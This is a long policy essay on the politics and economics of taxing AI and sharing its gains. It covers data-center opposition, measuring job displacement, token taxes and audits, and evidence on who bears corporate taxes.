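In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed paying for long-term income support with taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. Until then, he would use measures such as wage insurance, which makes up the difference when people have to take a lower-paying job. He also described hostility to data centers as largely an "outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI", a view close to the second premise.

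Anthropic published a policy framework alongside the essay. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, reports that the framework makes recommendations for three levels of unemployment: 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level, with permanent support recommended at the last. Unemployment was then 4.3%. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would presumably pay more for them if they expected a moderate tax instead of a ban.

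President Trump stated the third premise on the day Amodei's essay appeared. He told reporters that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", and added, "I think it'll make it very popular." He had already said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism for this existed. A president can win votes by handing out money even if it doesn't make anyone like AI.

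OpenAI's April 2026 paper mainly adds more ways to share the gains. Besides the public wealth fund, it suggests higher taxes on top earners' capital gains and on corporate income, and "taxes related to automated labor" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It also proposes trials of a four-day workweek with no loss of pay, according to The Decoder. In *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), Axios judged that such ideas would become viable only if AI caused enough disruption to scramble American political coalitions.

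*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, calling OpenAI "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out". She didn't think this was a reason to dismiss its paper. Executives may well understand the political risks to their companies better than most people do, but they have little reason to look for cases where people took the money and still objected.

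### How people withhold permission

Data centers give opponents their best opportunity, because a company can't build one without land and usually needs local approval. These are recent US counts of projects that local opposition stopped or held up:

| Period | Projects | Planned investment | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or stalled |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
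| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

The first three rows come from Data Center Watch, a tracking project at the company 10a Labs, as reported in Fortune (2026), Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The last row comes from another tracker, Relae, and leaves out delays, so it doesn't show that opposition fell. Relae's count of stopped projects more than doubled from seven a year earlier. According to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026), local governments formally denied seven projects and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five.

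Opponents of data centers no longer fight only individual projects. State legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. According to Data Center Watch, Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. Data center measures were prominent on the ballot in the November midterm elections, and some leading House Democrats have since called for a national moratorium on new data centers.

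Other efforts target AI development directly. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. *Claims Journal* reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings about AI's danger to humanity. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The magazine *Reason* reported that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

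This evidence shows that opponents can make AI development slower and more expensive, which is a weaker claim than the first premise. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but Fortune reports that construction began weeks later. A company that loses one site can often build at another, and a delayed project may still go ahead. A national moratorium would be much harder to avoid, and if Congress passed one because of public pressure, there would be little doubt about the first premise.

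The evidence from data centers is also mixed on the second premise. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, agrees with Amodei that fear for jobs is a primary cause of the opposition. It cites a Gallup poll in which more Americans opposed a local data center than a local nuclear plant, which suggests that they object to more than the building itself. But the column also lists complaints about higher electricity bills, lost tax revenue, greenhouse gas emissions, and vibrations that keep neighbors awake. Fortune (2026) cites studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade.

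If a company paid for the increase in residents' electricity bills, as Anthropic has pledged to do, the result could test some of these explanations. If opposition hardly fell, bills were probably not the main reason for it. Local payments may also work differently from a national dividend. A family might welcome $1,000 a year from a national fund and still oppose a nearby data center that keeps them awake.

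### Objections that money does not answer

Sanders and Casar both support sharing AI's gains as well as banning superintelligence, and there is nothing inconsistent in this.

Suppose a translator receives $1,000 a year from a public fund. If she fears that AI will help someone make a biological weapon, or that people will lose control of AI, the money doesn't reduce either danger. And if translating made her feel useful, even full pay for life wouldn't replace that. Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that people's need for meaning, purpose and agency is "ultimately more important" than their need for income, and that they worry about AI "because they correctly perceive that its risks are real".

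Supporters of sharing can reply that they don't have to persuade everyone. Suppose 60 voters in 100 want to halt AI, 40 of them because of the danger and 20 because they expect to end up poorer. A dividend that wins over 11 of those 20 would leave 49 in favor of a halt, which is less than a majority. The government could address the other 40 voters' fears separately. For example, Amodei wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models and the government to have the power to block dangerous ones. He also thinks income support and slower job losses would give society time to work out what people will do with their lives.

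The reply depends heavily on the numbers. If 55 voters were worried about danger and only five about money, no dividend could end the majority. The reply also changes the conclusion, because permission would depend on both safety rules and a dividend. If a government paid the dividend but skipped the safety rules, the 40 voters worried about danger would still be opposed.

### Buying silence

A payment can end protests even if it is much too small. Suppose a clerk loses $25,000 a year because of AI, and the government offers her a $1,000 yearly dividend. She takes it, since refusing wouldn't bring her job back. If she also stops protesting, perhaps because she is tired or thinks this is the best she will get, companies can say the public now accepts AI, even though she is still $24,000 a year worse off.

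Critics suspect that some of the companies' proposals are meant to work this way. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, called OpenAI's April paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", because its ideas would need huge political effort and he saw little sign of it. He suggested that the industry put its lobbying money behind the ideas. Tech Policy Press summed up part of the paper as "public costs, private gains". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Goldman that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the biggest donor to a political group that had attacked Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law.

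The best answer is that the clerk can judge for herself what $1,000 is worth. The money would help with her rent whatever the company's motives, and holding out for perfectly fair terms may leave her with nothing. Critics can also hold companies to promises they make in public. OpenAI has since funded 14 independent projects to test and challenge its ideas, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

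This is a good answer if the clerk can take the money and keep complaining. She can if the law guarantees the dividend however people vote or protest. If a company could stop the payments when Congress passed a rule it disliked, recipients would have a reason to keep quiet. A one-time donation of shares is safer than a yearly contribution because the company can't take the shares back.

### A state that depends on AI revenue

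A state that taxes AI companies has the same conflict of interest as one that owns AI shares, and the conflict grows as more of its revenue comes from them. Suppose a country raises $1 trillion a year in taxes, with $50 billion of it from AI companies. A year-long pause that halved the AI revenue would cost $25 billion, or 2.5% of the budget. If AI companies supplied $400 billion, the same pause would cost 20% of the budget, and ministers would have to cut pensions or schools to pay for it.

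So the more effectively sharing the gains wins public permission, the harder it becomes for the public to withdraw it. This should worry even people who want AI development to continue, because they may one day need a government that can stop a dangerous model quickly.

Defenders of sharing have several answers. Governments collect a lot of money from cigarettes and still restrict smoking. A country that depends on AI revenue has a reason to prevent accidents that would ruin the industry. It could save most of the revenue in a fund and spend only a small part each year, so that a pause would barely affect the current budget. It could also rely on a broad consumption tax, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, though a pause would still reduce the revenue if AI produced much of what people bought. And AI companies would lobby even a government with no financial stake.

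A savings fund seems the most useful of these, because it reduces the immediate cost of saying no. The incentive to prevent accidents is less reassuring, because it is strong for a harm that would reduce revenue before the next election but weak for a small chance of catastrophe ten years later.

### Winners who could pay and winners who do

Many defenses of automation rest on the claim that the winners gain more than the losers lose. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks turned this idea into a test. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay.

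Suppose AI raises an engineer's income by $60,000 a year and lowers a clerk's by $25,000. If the engineer paid the clerk $30,000, the engineer would still be $30,000 ahead and the clerk $5,000 ahead. The change therefore passes the test, even if the engineer keeps the whole $60,000, because the payment only has to be possible.

A change that passes the test produces enough money to make both people better off, but that gives the clerk no reason to accept it if nobody pays her. The test also counts every dollar equally, although $25,000 may be half her income and might hardly matter to someone rich who gains it. Kaldor himself thought whether to pay was a political question that economics couldn't settle.

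If the clerk receives the $30,000, she can no longer object that AI has made her poorer. She may still have good grounds to object to the danger, to the loss of her work, and to having had no say in the price. If she could be paid but isn't, all of these objections remain.

Most of the payments the companies have offered are still only possibilities. Anthropic's framework reserves permanent support for an "unprecedented" level of unemployment, so a clerk who loses her job while unemployment is 4.3% cannot count on it. In Jackson and Kanik's model, an AI monopoly's early profits are too small to cover workers' losses, so the first people to lose work might go uncompensated even if the company gave up all its profits.

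Delay also weakens the fourth premise. In August, Amodei said AI suffered from "a crisis of trust" and that ordinary people always suspected companies and governments of finding a new way to cheat them. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that he didn't think marketing could fix this. An advertisement saying AI will cure cancer would look deceptive, he said, and "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." By the same reasoning, a check that arrives should persuade more people than a plan for a larger one. In May, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*, OpenAI's foundation committed $250 million, less than a dollar for each American, to help workers and communities and to test new ways of sharing AI's gains.

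## Can displacement or AI use be measured well enough to tax?

To tax displacement, a government needs to know which firms replaced workers with machines, and to tax AI use, it needs to know how much AI each firm used. Existing tax records don't show either directly, and once a tax depends on this information, firms will have a reason to misreport it.

### Asking employers why they cut jobs

Since March 2025, New York State's form for giving advance notice of large layoffs has included a question about whether technological innovation or automation caused them. Firms currently pay nothing for answering yes. If that answer led to a charge of $10,000 per person laid off, few firms would give it, and most could point to another cause, such as weak sales or a reorganization. A tax inspector would then have to prove that the firm would have kept its staff without the software.

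The notices also miss many lost jobs. New York firms with fewer than 50 full-time employees don't have to file one, and a larger firm can cut jobs without filing by not replacing people who leave or by using contractors. If a bank replaces an outside call center of 200 people with a chatbot, the bank has laid off nobody. The call center files the notice and can truthfully give the loss of a client as the reason.

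Companies' public statements are no more reliable. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* reports that Salesforce let go of 4,000 customer support staff in 2025 because AI agents had made the work more productive. But DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, warns that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. Investors may prefer to hear about AI than about years of overhiring. A study cited by The Globe and Mail found that AI adoption caused fewer than 5% of a year's US layoffs. A tax would reverse the incentive, so firms that now exaggerate AI's role would start to deny it.

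Businesses are probably franker with statistical agencies than in layoff notices, because their answers to the agencies have no consequences for them. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) reports that about 6% of Canadian businesses using AI told Statistics Canada they had cut employment because of it. That share held steady while the proportion of businesses using AI doubled from 6% to 12%, so fewer than one Canadian business in a hundred reported such cuts. Nobody knows how many people these businesses let go. If the tax office could see the replies, businesses would soon be no franker in them than in layoff notices.

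### Scoring occupations instead of firms

Researchers often avoid the question of motive by scoring occupations by their exposure to AI. For the score that Mehdi and Frenette use, experts judge how well AI can imitate abilities such as writing, reasoning and memorizing. Researchers then combine these judgments with a US database of the abilities each occupation needs. A separate score estimates whether AI is more likely to help people in the job than to replace them. Nurses and teachers score high on both. Data entry clerks, retail salespeople, accountants and software engineers score high on exposure but lower on the second score, so in theory AI could replace more of their work.

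These scores describe what AI could do, but a firm may have legal or financial reasons not to use it. They also can't distinguish between firms. Two accounting offices with the same staff get the same score even if one has automated its invoices and the other has bought nothing. In the Canadian version, "high exposure" means that an occupation scores above the median, so the number of highly exposed occupations would stay the same even if AI became twice as good at everything.

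If a government taxed firms for cutting jobs in exposed occupations, firms would have a reason to change job titles. A firm could rename its data entry clerks "customer coordinators" a year before dismissing them.

### What the 2026 labor market studies found

The best-known evidence combines exposure scores with payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP, and sort occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds rose by about 10% in the three less exposed groups and fell by about 11% in the other two. Young workers' employment in the two more exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable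 gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

The gap comes from hiring. Young people in the most exposed jobs did not lose or leave them more often than other young people, but firms hired fewer young people into those jobs. Similarly, Bank of Canada researchers found that unemployed people now have more trouble getting exposed jobs, while people who already hold such jobs are no more likely to lose or leave them. The gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, according to The Logic. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, published by Banque de France in October 2026, reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. A tax on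 layoffs would collect nothing from a firm that had only stopped hiring.

It is still unclear how much of the American gap is due to AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also find that young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halves to about 9 points and is not statistically significant. Firms may have cut graduate hiring because of AI or for unrelated reasons. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed jobs were already following different trends before ChatGPT.

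There are also reasons to suspect AI. The gap has widened from 15% to 19% since July 2025, long after interest rates peaked. It is concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's model Claude to do tasks for them, and doesn't appear where they mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves.

Statistics Canada has found no broad effect of AI on employment. Using a household survey, Mehdi and Frenette find that employment among employees aged 15 to 29 grew by roughly 5% between November 2022 and December 2025, with no statistically significant difference between jobs more and less exposed to AI, although the number of coders under 30 stagnated. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reported in November that a newer study from the agency reached a similar conclusion about youth hiring, which also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. In *The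 Weakest Link*, Royer and Tapp (2026) find that the weakness in Canada's youth job market is concentrated among teenagers, few of whom would be doing office work exposed to AI.

These results conflict less than they seem. A survey that groups 22- to 25-year-olds with 15-year-olds, and software engineers with shop assistants, could easily miss an effect on the older group in a few professions. The Canadian studies are good evidence against mass displacement so far, but weaker evidence against a narrow effect on young professionals.

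### Why an average cannot produce a tax bill

Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, a tax office would not know which firms to charge. Suppose 100 accounting firms together employ 810 young people, but would have employed 1,000 without AI, an average of ten each. A firm that employs three may have lost its largest client, while one that employs ten may have planned to employ twenty and bought AI software instead. Payroll records show how many people each firm employs, but the tax would depend on how many it would have employed without AI.

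AI World describes a 2025 study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum that comes closer to measuring AI use at individual firms. It uses résumés and job ads covering 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, and counts a firm as an AI adopter if it has advertised for people to integrate AI into its work. Junior hiring at the adopters slowed sharply from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing. But if such an ad triggered a tax, a firm could avoid the tax by hiring a consultant instead of advertising.

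Charging every firm that uses AI would not solve the problem either. In France, 67% of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026, according to Genre and Parpais (2026). In a survey of euro area firms examined by Banque de France (2026), heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services tended to expect faster employment growth. Some of them may be taking business from competitors that lay people off, so a worker may be displaced by a firm that never employed her. A new company that uses AI from its first day has no existing staff to dismiss, so a tax on displacement would miss it and fall on its older rivals.

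### Counting robots

A tax on machines doesn't require counting displaced workers, but it does require a definition of a machine. "What counts as one robot?" asks Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). The packing firm could buy six machines with one arm each or one machine with six arms. Katz and Zwick doubt that a tax office could tell which software replaces workers. Even a single product could be hard to classify, because the same accounting program might let one firm dismiss two clerks and another take on more clients with the staff it has.

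Xavier Oberson, a tax law professor in Geneva whom Transformer quotes, would tax a robot on an imputed salary, roughly what its owner would have paid people for the work. He modeled this on a Swiss tax that treats homeowners as if they paid themselves rent. An assessor can estimate that rent from similar houses nearby, but estimating a robot's salary requires knowing how many people it replaced and what they earned. That might be possible in the first year, but twenty years later the firm may be on its third machine and the occupation may no longer exist.

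Another proposal, from the accounting professor Bret Bogenschneider, would reduce the tax deduction for interest on loans that firms use to replace jobs with AI or robots. It would work through existing tax returns, but a firm that borrows for several purposes could assign the loan to a new warehouse and pay for the robots from its own cash.

### What a token measures

Tokens look easier to count. Before a language model processes a text, software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model then generates its answer one token at a time. In English, a million tokens are roughly 750,000 words. AI companies already count tokens because they charge many business customers per million.

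But the number of tokens in a sentence depends on the tokenizer and on the language, as Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position*, so a token is not a standard unit like a liter or a kilowatt-hour. If a developer redesigned its tokenizer so that each token covered twice as much text, a fixed charge per token would raise half as much from the same work. Irwin and colleagues aren't very worried about this, because they expect more efficient tokenizers to save energy. They worry more that people could pay different amounts of tax on the same message depending on its language, and they would set separate rates to correct for that.

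The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how much human work an answer replaces. A thousand tokens might hold a set of birthday jokes or a contract clause that a lawyer would have taken an hour to write and charged $300 for. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would come to a twentieth of a cent on either.

### A fixed charge and a falling price

The investor Mark Cuban has suggested a tax of at most 50 cents per million tokens. At that ceiling, the tax would add 5% to the price of a model that charges $10 per million tokens, 50% at $1 and 500% at 10 cents. A fixed charge therefore becomes a larger share of the price as AI gets cheaper. A legislature could keep lowering the charge as prices fell, but any single charge would still add a larger percentage to the price of the cheap models a student might use than to that of the expensive ones that are likelier to replace a lawyer.

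Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California in 2026, proposed charging large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data they process. He didn't specify the fraction. If the unit were a token, even a tenth of a cent would come to $1,000 per million tokens, a hundred times their $10 price.

A tax at Cuban's ceiling of 50 cents per million tokens would raise a modest sum. The blogger ranbeer estimates that businesses buying AI by the token used about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month in late 2025. At that volume, the tax would have raised about $9 billion a year worldwide, if nobody had cut back on their use. By comparison, the US government expects to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government.

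A tax set as a percentage of the AI company's revenue adjusts automatically as token prices change. At 5%, it is 50 cents on $10 worth of tokens and 5 cents on $1 worth. It also doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits text into tokens. Its weakness is that it rises and falls with spending on AI, regardless of how much labor the AI replaces. Suppose a firm replaces a clerk on a $50,000 salary with AI that costs $2,000 a year. A 5% tax raises $100, while payroll taxes on the clerk's salary came to $7,650. If competition halves the price of the AI, the tax raises only $50, although the firm still employs one fewer clerk.

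### How a token audit would work

Despite its name, the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose is also a percentage of the price. If the rate is 10% and a customer's tokens cost $1, the AI company owes 10 cents. Irwin and colleagues still want an independent count of tokens, because only the company can see everything its model does. Many models generate long hidden notes before they answer, and an outsider who sees only the answer can't easily tell how long the notes were. A company might charge customers for 10,000 tokens and report 6,000 to the tax office. It could also secretly run a cheaper model than the one it claims to sell.

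The proposed audit relies on the cloud company whose computers run the model, and has three stages:

1. The cloud company keeps its own log of token use, and the tax office compares it with the AI company's report. This is a "black-box" audit because nobody looks inside the model.
2. If the count can't be verified, the AI company pays a standard amount based on average token use for that type of model and language. Norway has used a similar method, called a norm tax, to stop companies understating what they owe.
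3. If that fails too, the AI company has to show outside auditors how the model generates its answers. This "white-box" audit is the most reliable and the most intrusive, since it may expose trade secrets.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only the third stage would work today, because nobody has solved the technical problems of the first two. They suggest research on hidden statistical marks in a model's output and on secure areas of a chip that could certify a count.

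Google runs its own models in its own data centers, so under this scheme it would also be checking itself. Irwin and colleagues would put the same duties on such a combined company, but the check still wouldn't be independent. The standard amount could also tempt companies whose answers use many tokens to make their counts hard to verify. If the average answer takes 3,000 tokens and a company's answers take 10,000, the company would be better off if the tax office couldn't verify its count.

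A percentage tax on AI sales may be able to rely largely on ordinary accounts. An inspector can compare the sales an AI company reports with the invoices its business customers keep, and customers who deduct the cost from their own taxes have no reason to understate it. Sales are harder to measure when AI is bundled with other products. If office software costs $30 a month and includes an AI assistant, the seller can claim that the assistant accounts for only $2 of the price.

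### AI that nobody sells

A tax on sales also misses AI that a company uses without buying it. An AI developer can have its own model write its software, and a search company can put its own model's answers in its search results. A government could tax such use as if the company had bought the AI at the market price, but it would have to trust the company's own records of how much it used.

Downloadable models leave a bigger gap. A bank can download one for free and run it on its own servers, leaving no sales for an AI company to report and no log with a cloud company. Irwin and colleagues suggest that governments could close the gap with an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. Until these exist, a high tax would push large firms toward running their own models, while a ten-person office without servers would keep paying the tax.

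Foreign providers are a more familiar problem. Irwin and colleagues would collect the tax where the customer is, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its data centers abroad. Many countries already make foreign sellers of digital services register for value-added tax this way. But collecting from a small foreign company with no local office is difficult, and the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies. A firm can also import finished work. If it sends its bookkeeping to a foreign company that uses AI, the tax office at home sees only a bill for bookkeeping and not the AI use.

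These gaps would matter less for a tax on final users only, which Irwin and colleagues favor, because such a tax would exempt the bank anyway. They matter far more for a tax like Steyer's, which his campaign said would apply to large-scale corporate use and not to consumers.

### Bases a tax office could use now

Several of the bases that Ramzanali lists already leave records that a tax office can check:

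| Base | Existing records | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| AI sales, taxed as a percentage | Invoices and company accounts | In-house use, downloaded models, underpriced bundles |
| All dismissals, whatever the reason | Payroll and unemployment insurance records | Hiring that never happens, work moved to contractors |
| Data centers' electricity | Utility meters | Computing abroad, power generated on site |
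| AI chips | Sales and customs records | Chips already in use, computing rented abroad |

The most practical way to tax AI use is to charge a percentage of AI sales. Countries with a value-added tax could collect it through that system. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that he would rather extend value-added taxes to more digital services than create a special AI tax. The United States has no value-added tax, so Congress would have to write new rules on which sales count as AI.

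Electricity and chips are easier to measure than tokens, but they are a less accurate measure of the work AI does. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a model that writes the code for a website. If its developer can produce the same code with half the computation, the tax owed on computation falls by half, even though the model still replaces as much human work. An electricity tax would have much the same problem.

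A charge on all dismissals is the closest workable substitute for a tax on displacement. Employers couldn't avoid it by denying that AI was the reason. But a restaurant that dismissed staff because it lost customers would pay as much per person as a bank that replaced staff with a chatbot.

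## Who ends up paying

A company that pays a tax may recover some of it by charging customers more or paying workers less. How much it recovers depends mainly on how easily each group can avoid the taxed activity.

### Sharing a tax between buyers and sellers

Economists measure this ability with elasticities. Let *D* be the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and *S* the percentage by which sellers cut their output when they keep 1% less per sale. In a competitive market, the buyers' share of a small tax is

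*S* / (*S* + *D*).

If *S* is 2 and *D* is 1, buyers bear two thirds of the tax. Suppose an AI service costs $10 and the government adds a tax of 30 cents. The price rises to $10.20, and the seller keeps $9.90. Customers pay 2% more, so they buy 2% less. Sellers keep 1% less, so they supply 2% less, which matches the drop in demand.

Both numbers change with time and with the design of the tax. This year, the amount of computing power in data centers is nearly fixed, so *S* is close to zero and its owners would bear most of a tax on AI services. Over several years, investors can build fewer data centers, which raises *S* and shifts more of the tax to customers. If the tax covers one company but not its rivals, customers can switch to the rivals, so the company bears most of the tax.

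The formula assumes that no seller is large enough to set the price. Suppose a monopolist sells subscriptions that cost it $20 each. Nobody will pay more than $100, and each $1 increase in price loses it the same number of customers. Its most profitable price is $60, and a tax of $10 per subscription raises that to $65, so customers pay half the tax. Under competition, the tax would raise the price from $20 to $30. But if every 1% increase in price lost the monopolist 2% of its customers, its most profitable price would be twice its cost, and the $10 tax would raise the price by $20. Market power can therefore reduce or increase the amount that a tax adds to the price.

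A tax on rents gives a company no reason to change its price, so in the standard account shareholders bear the whole tax. Gale and Thorpe (2024) dispute this, citing evidence from the United States and Europe that firms share rents with their workers, especially managers and other high earners. If they are right, an AI company's engineers and executives would bear part of a tax on its rents.

### What happened when corporate taxes changed

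Most of the evidence comes from ordinary corporate taxes, which fall on some of the normal return as well as on economic rents. In *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?*, Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2016) compared US areas where business taxes changed by different amounts. They tracked wages, housing rents, population and the number of business establishments over ten years, and used a model to infer the effect on profits. Owners bore about 40% of the tax, workers 30% to 35%, and landowners 25% to 30%.

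Owners bear a large share of the tax because many firms would lose more by moving than by paying. California taxed corporate profits at nearly 10% and neighboring Nevada did not tax them, yet California had one in nine of the country's business establishments. A technology firm that does best in Silicon Valley will accept a somewhat higher tax to stay there.

Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2024) later added data on existing firms' hiring and on local productivity. They also corrected the model to reflect that firms drawn in by a tax cut tend to be less productive. The owners' estimated share rose to about half, and the workers' share was 25% to 40%, though the owners' share ranged from 33% to 65% across versions of the new model.

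German workers seem to bear more. Each German municipality sets its own local business tax rate, while federal law defines the taxable profits. Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch (2013), in *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?*, matched 6,802 rate changes, nearly all increases, to social security records. Wages grew more slowly after a municipality raised its rate, and workers bore about 51% of the burden. Young, female and low-skilled workers lost the most.

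The 2017 US tax cut was much larger. It lowered the top rate from 35% to 21% for C corporations, which pay corporate tax themselves, and gave a smaller cut to S corporations, whose owners pay the tax on their personal returns. *Corporate Tax Cuts, Firm Growth, and Workers' Earnings* (Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues, 2026) used tax records up to 2019 to compare C and S corporations of similar size in the same industry. Owners received 60% of the gains, executives 8%, other highly paid workers 32% and low-paid workers none. UCLA Economics' *How a Historic Corporate Tax Cut Reshaped the U.S. Economy* reports the underlying changes: payouts to shareholders rose by 18.2%, executive pay rose by 2.3%, and the median worker's earnings did not detectably change.

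The Tax Foundation objects that this comparison can't capture other parts of the 2017 law, such as faster deductions for equipment, which may raise wages later. *Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History* (Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick, 2024) does estimate a long-run gain for workers, but of less than $1,000 per employee. Salmon (2025) concludes from the wider literature that workers may bear a substantial share of the tax, particularly in countries open to trade and foreign investment.

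Customers may pay too. In *Corporate Taxes and Retail Prices*, Baker, Sun and Yannelis (2020) estimate that consumers bear about half of US state corporate taxes, and more where there is less competition. They separated the effect of a producer's tax from local demand by using goods made in one state and sold in another.

The estimates that put half the burden on owners, half on workers and half on consumers add up to more than 100% because the studies cover different taxes and each leaves somebody out. Suárez Serrato and Zidar divide the burden among owners, workers and landowners, with no separate share for consumers, and Fuest and colleagues treat any effect of a municipal tax on consumer prices as minor. Applying any one of these percentages to an AI tax would be a mistake.

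The companies that an AI tax would mostly affect are missing from the best US data. Kennedy and colleagues exclude publicly traded firms and any with sales above $10 billion, which rules out Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. The German study does include some very large firms, foreign-owned firms and firms that operate in several places, and the effect on wages at those firms was close to zero. Fuest and colleagues suggest that such firms are better at shifting their profits to places with lower taxes. If so, the tax doesn't reduce their workers' wages because the companies avoid paying it, and the government collects less.

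A profits tax normally lowers wages because firms invest less, so workers have less equipment and produce less. That explanation may not apply to AI either. If the equipment is software that replaces clerks, having less of it could raise clerks' pay, as it does in the robot tax models, while still lowering engineers' pay. It seems safer to assume that AI companies' highly paid staff would share the burden with shareholders, as they shared the gains in 2017.

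### Where the profits are in late 2026

In November 2026 Xinhua reported that the chipmaker Nvidia had earned $65.3 billion in one quarter, on revenue of $115.8 billion. According to Fortune, Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing. Much of what customers pay for Anthropic's models therefore goes to its computing suppliers, and some of that goes on to chipmakers.

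An extra 10% tax on profits would take about $6.5 billion a quarter from Nvidia at this level of profit and nothing from Anthropic. A 3% tax on revenue would cost Anthropic $510 million, which would nearly double its operating loss if it couldn't raise its prices. Anthropic did make an operating profit in the second quarter, so it may soon owe a profits tax too. But companies can usually set past losses against later profits, which would delay the tax revenue further.

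In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they think most of the profits from a new technology have usually gone to the owners of things that complement it, rather than to its developers. For example, most of the growth that railroads made possible went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried.

A profits tax limited to companies that build AI models would therefore miss most of today's rents. A general tax on high profits would reach chip and cloud companies without anyone having to decide which of them count as AI companies. It would also capture the rents if they later moved to banks or drug companies that use AI especially well. If competition instead passed the gains to customers, few rents would be left to tax, and a consumption tax would raise more.

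Nvidia's profits, however, are an unreliable source of tax revenue. An AI developer that runs at a loss pays for part of its computing with investors' money, so some of the profit on AI chips comes from investors' hopes for AI rather than from savings that AI has already produced. If those investors lost confidence, the revenue could fall quickly, perhaps while AI was still displacing workers.

### Taxing AI companies at home or where people use AI

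A government gains little from an AI company's profits if it can't tax them. Suppose an insurance company in Ghana replaces its clerks with an American AI model that costs $2 million a year. Ghana loses the income tax the clerks paid. If countries tax AI companies where the companies reside, the United States taxes any profit the developer makes, and Ghana receives nothing from the developer. If countries tax AI where people use it, Ghana can collect $100,000 a year from a 5% tax on the price, even while the developer is losing money.

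This is why a country without AI companies would generally prefer to tax use. Growiec and colleagues model such a country, where all income from foreign-owned AI and equipment goes abroad. They observe that inequality among its residents is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems receive that income.

Ghana's tax might still fall on the Ghanaian insurer. If the developer can sell the same computing time elsewhere at full price, it has no reason to accept less in Ghana, so *S* is very high and the insurer pays nearly all of the tax. If the developer has spare computing power, serving one more customer costs it little, and it may absorb part of the tax to keep the sale. Small countries can therefore tax foreign AI companies' rents only to the extent that those companies would rather earn less there than leave.

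Some US states tax a share of a company's national profit in proportion to its sales in the state, a compromise that countries could copy. Under a similar international rule, a developer with $1 billion in profit and 2% of its sales in Ghana would owe Ghana tax on $20 million. Suárez Serrato and Zidar point out that this makes a firm's location matter less to its tax bill, because moving an office doesn't change where its customers are. A company with no profit would again owe nothing, though, and countries would have to agree on how to measure total profit. The United States would have to give up revenue from its own companies, and it has already threatened tariffs against countries that tax them.

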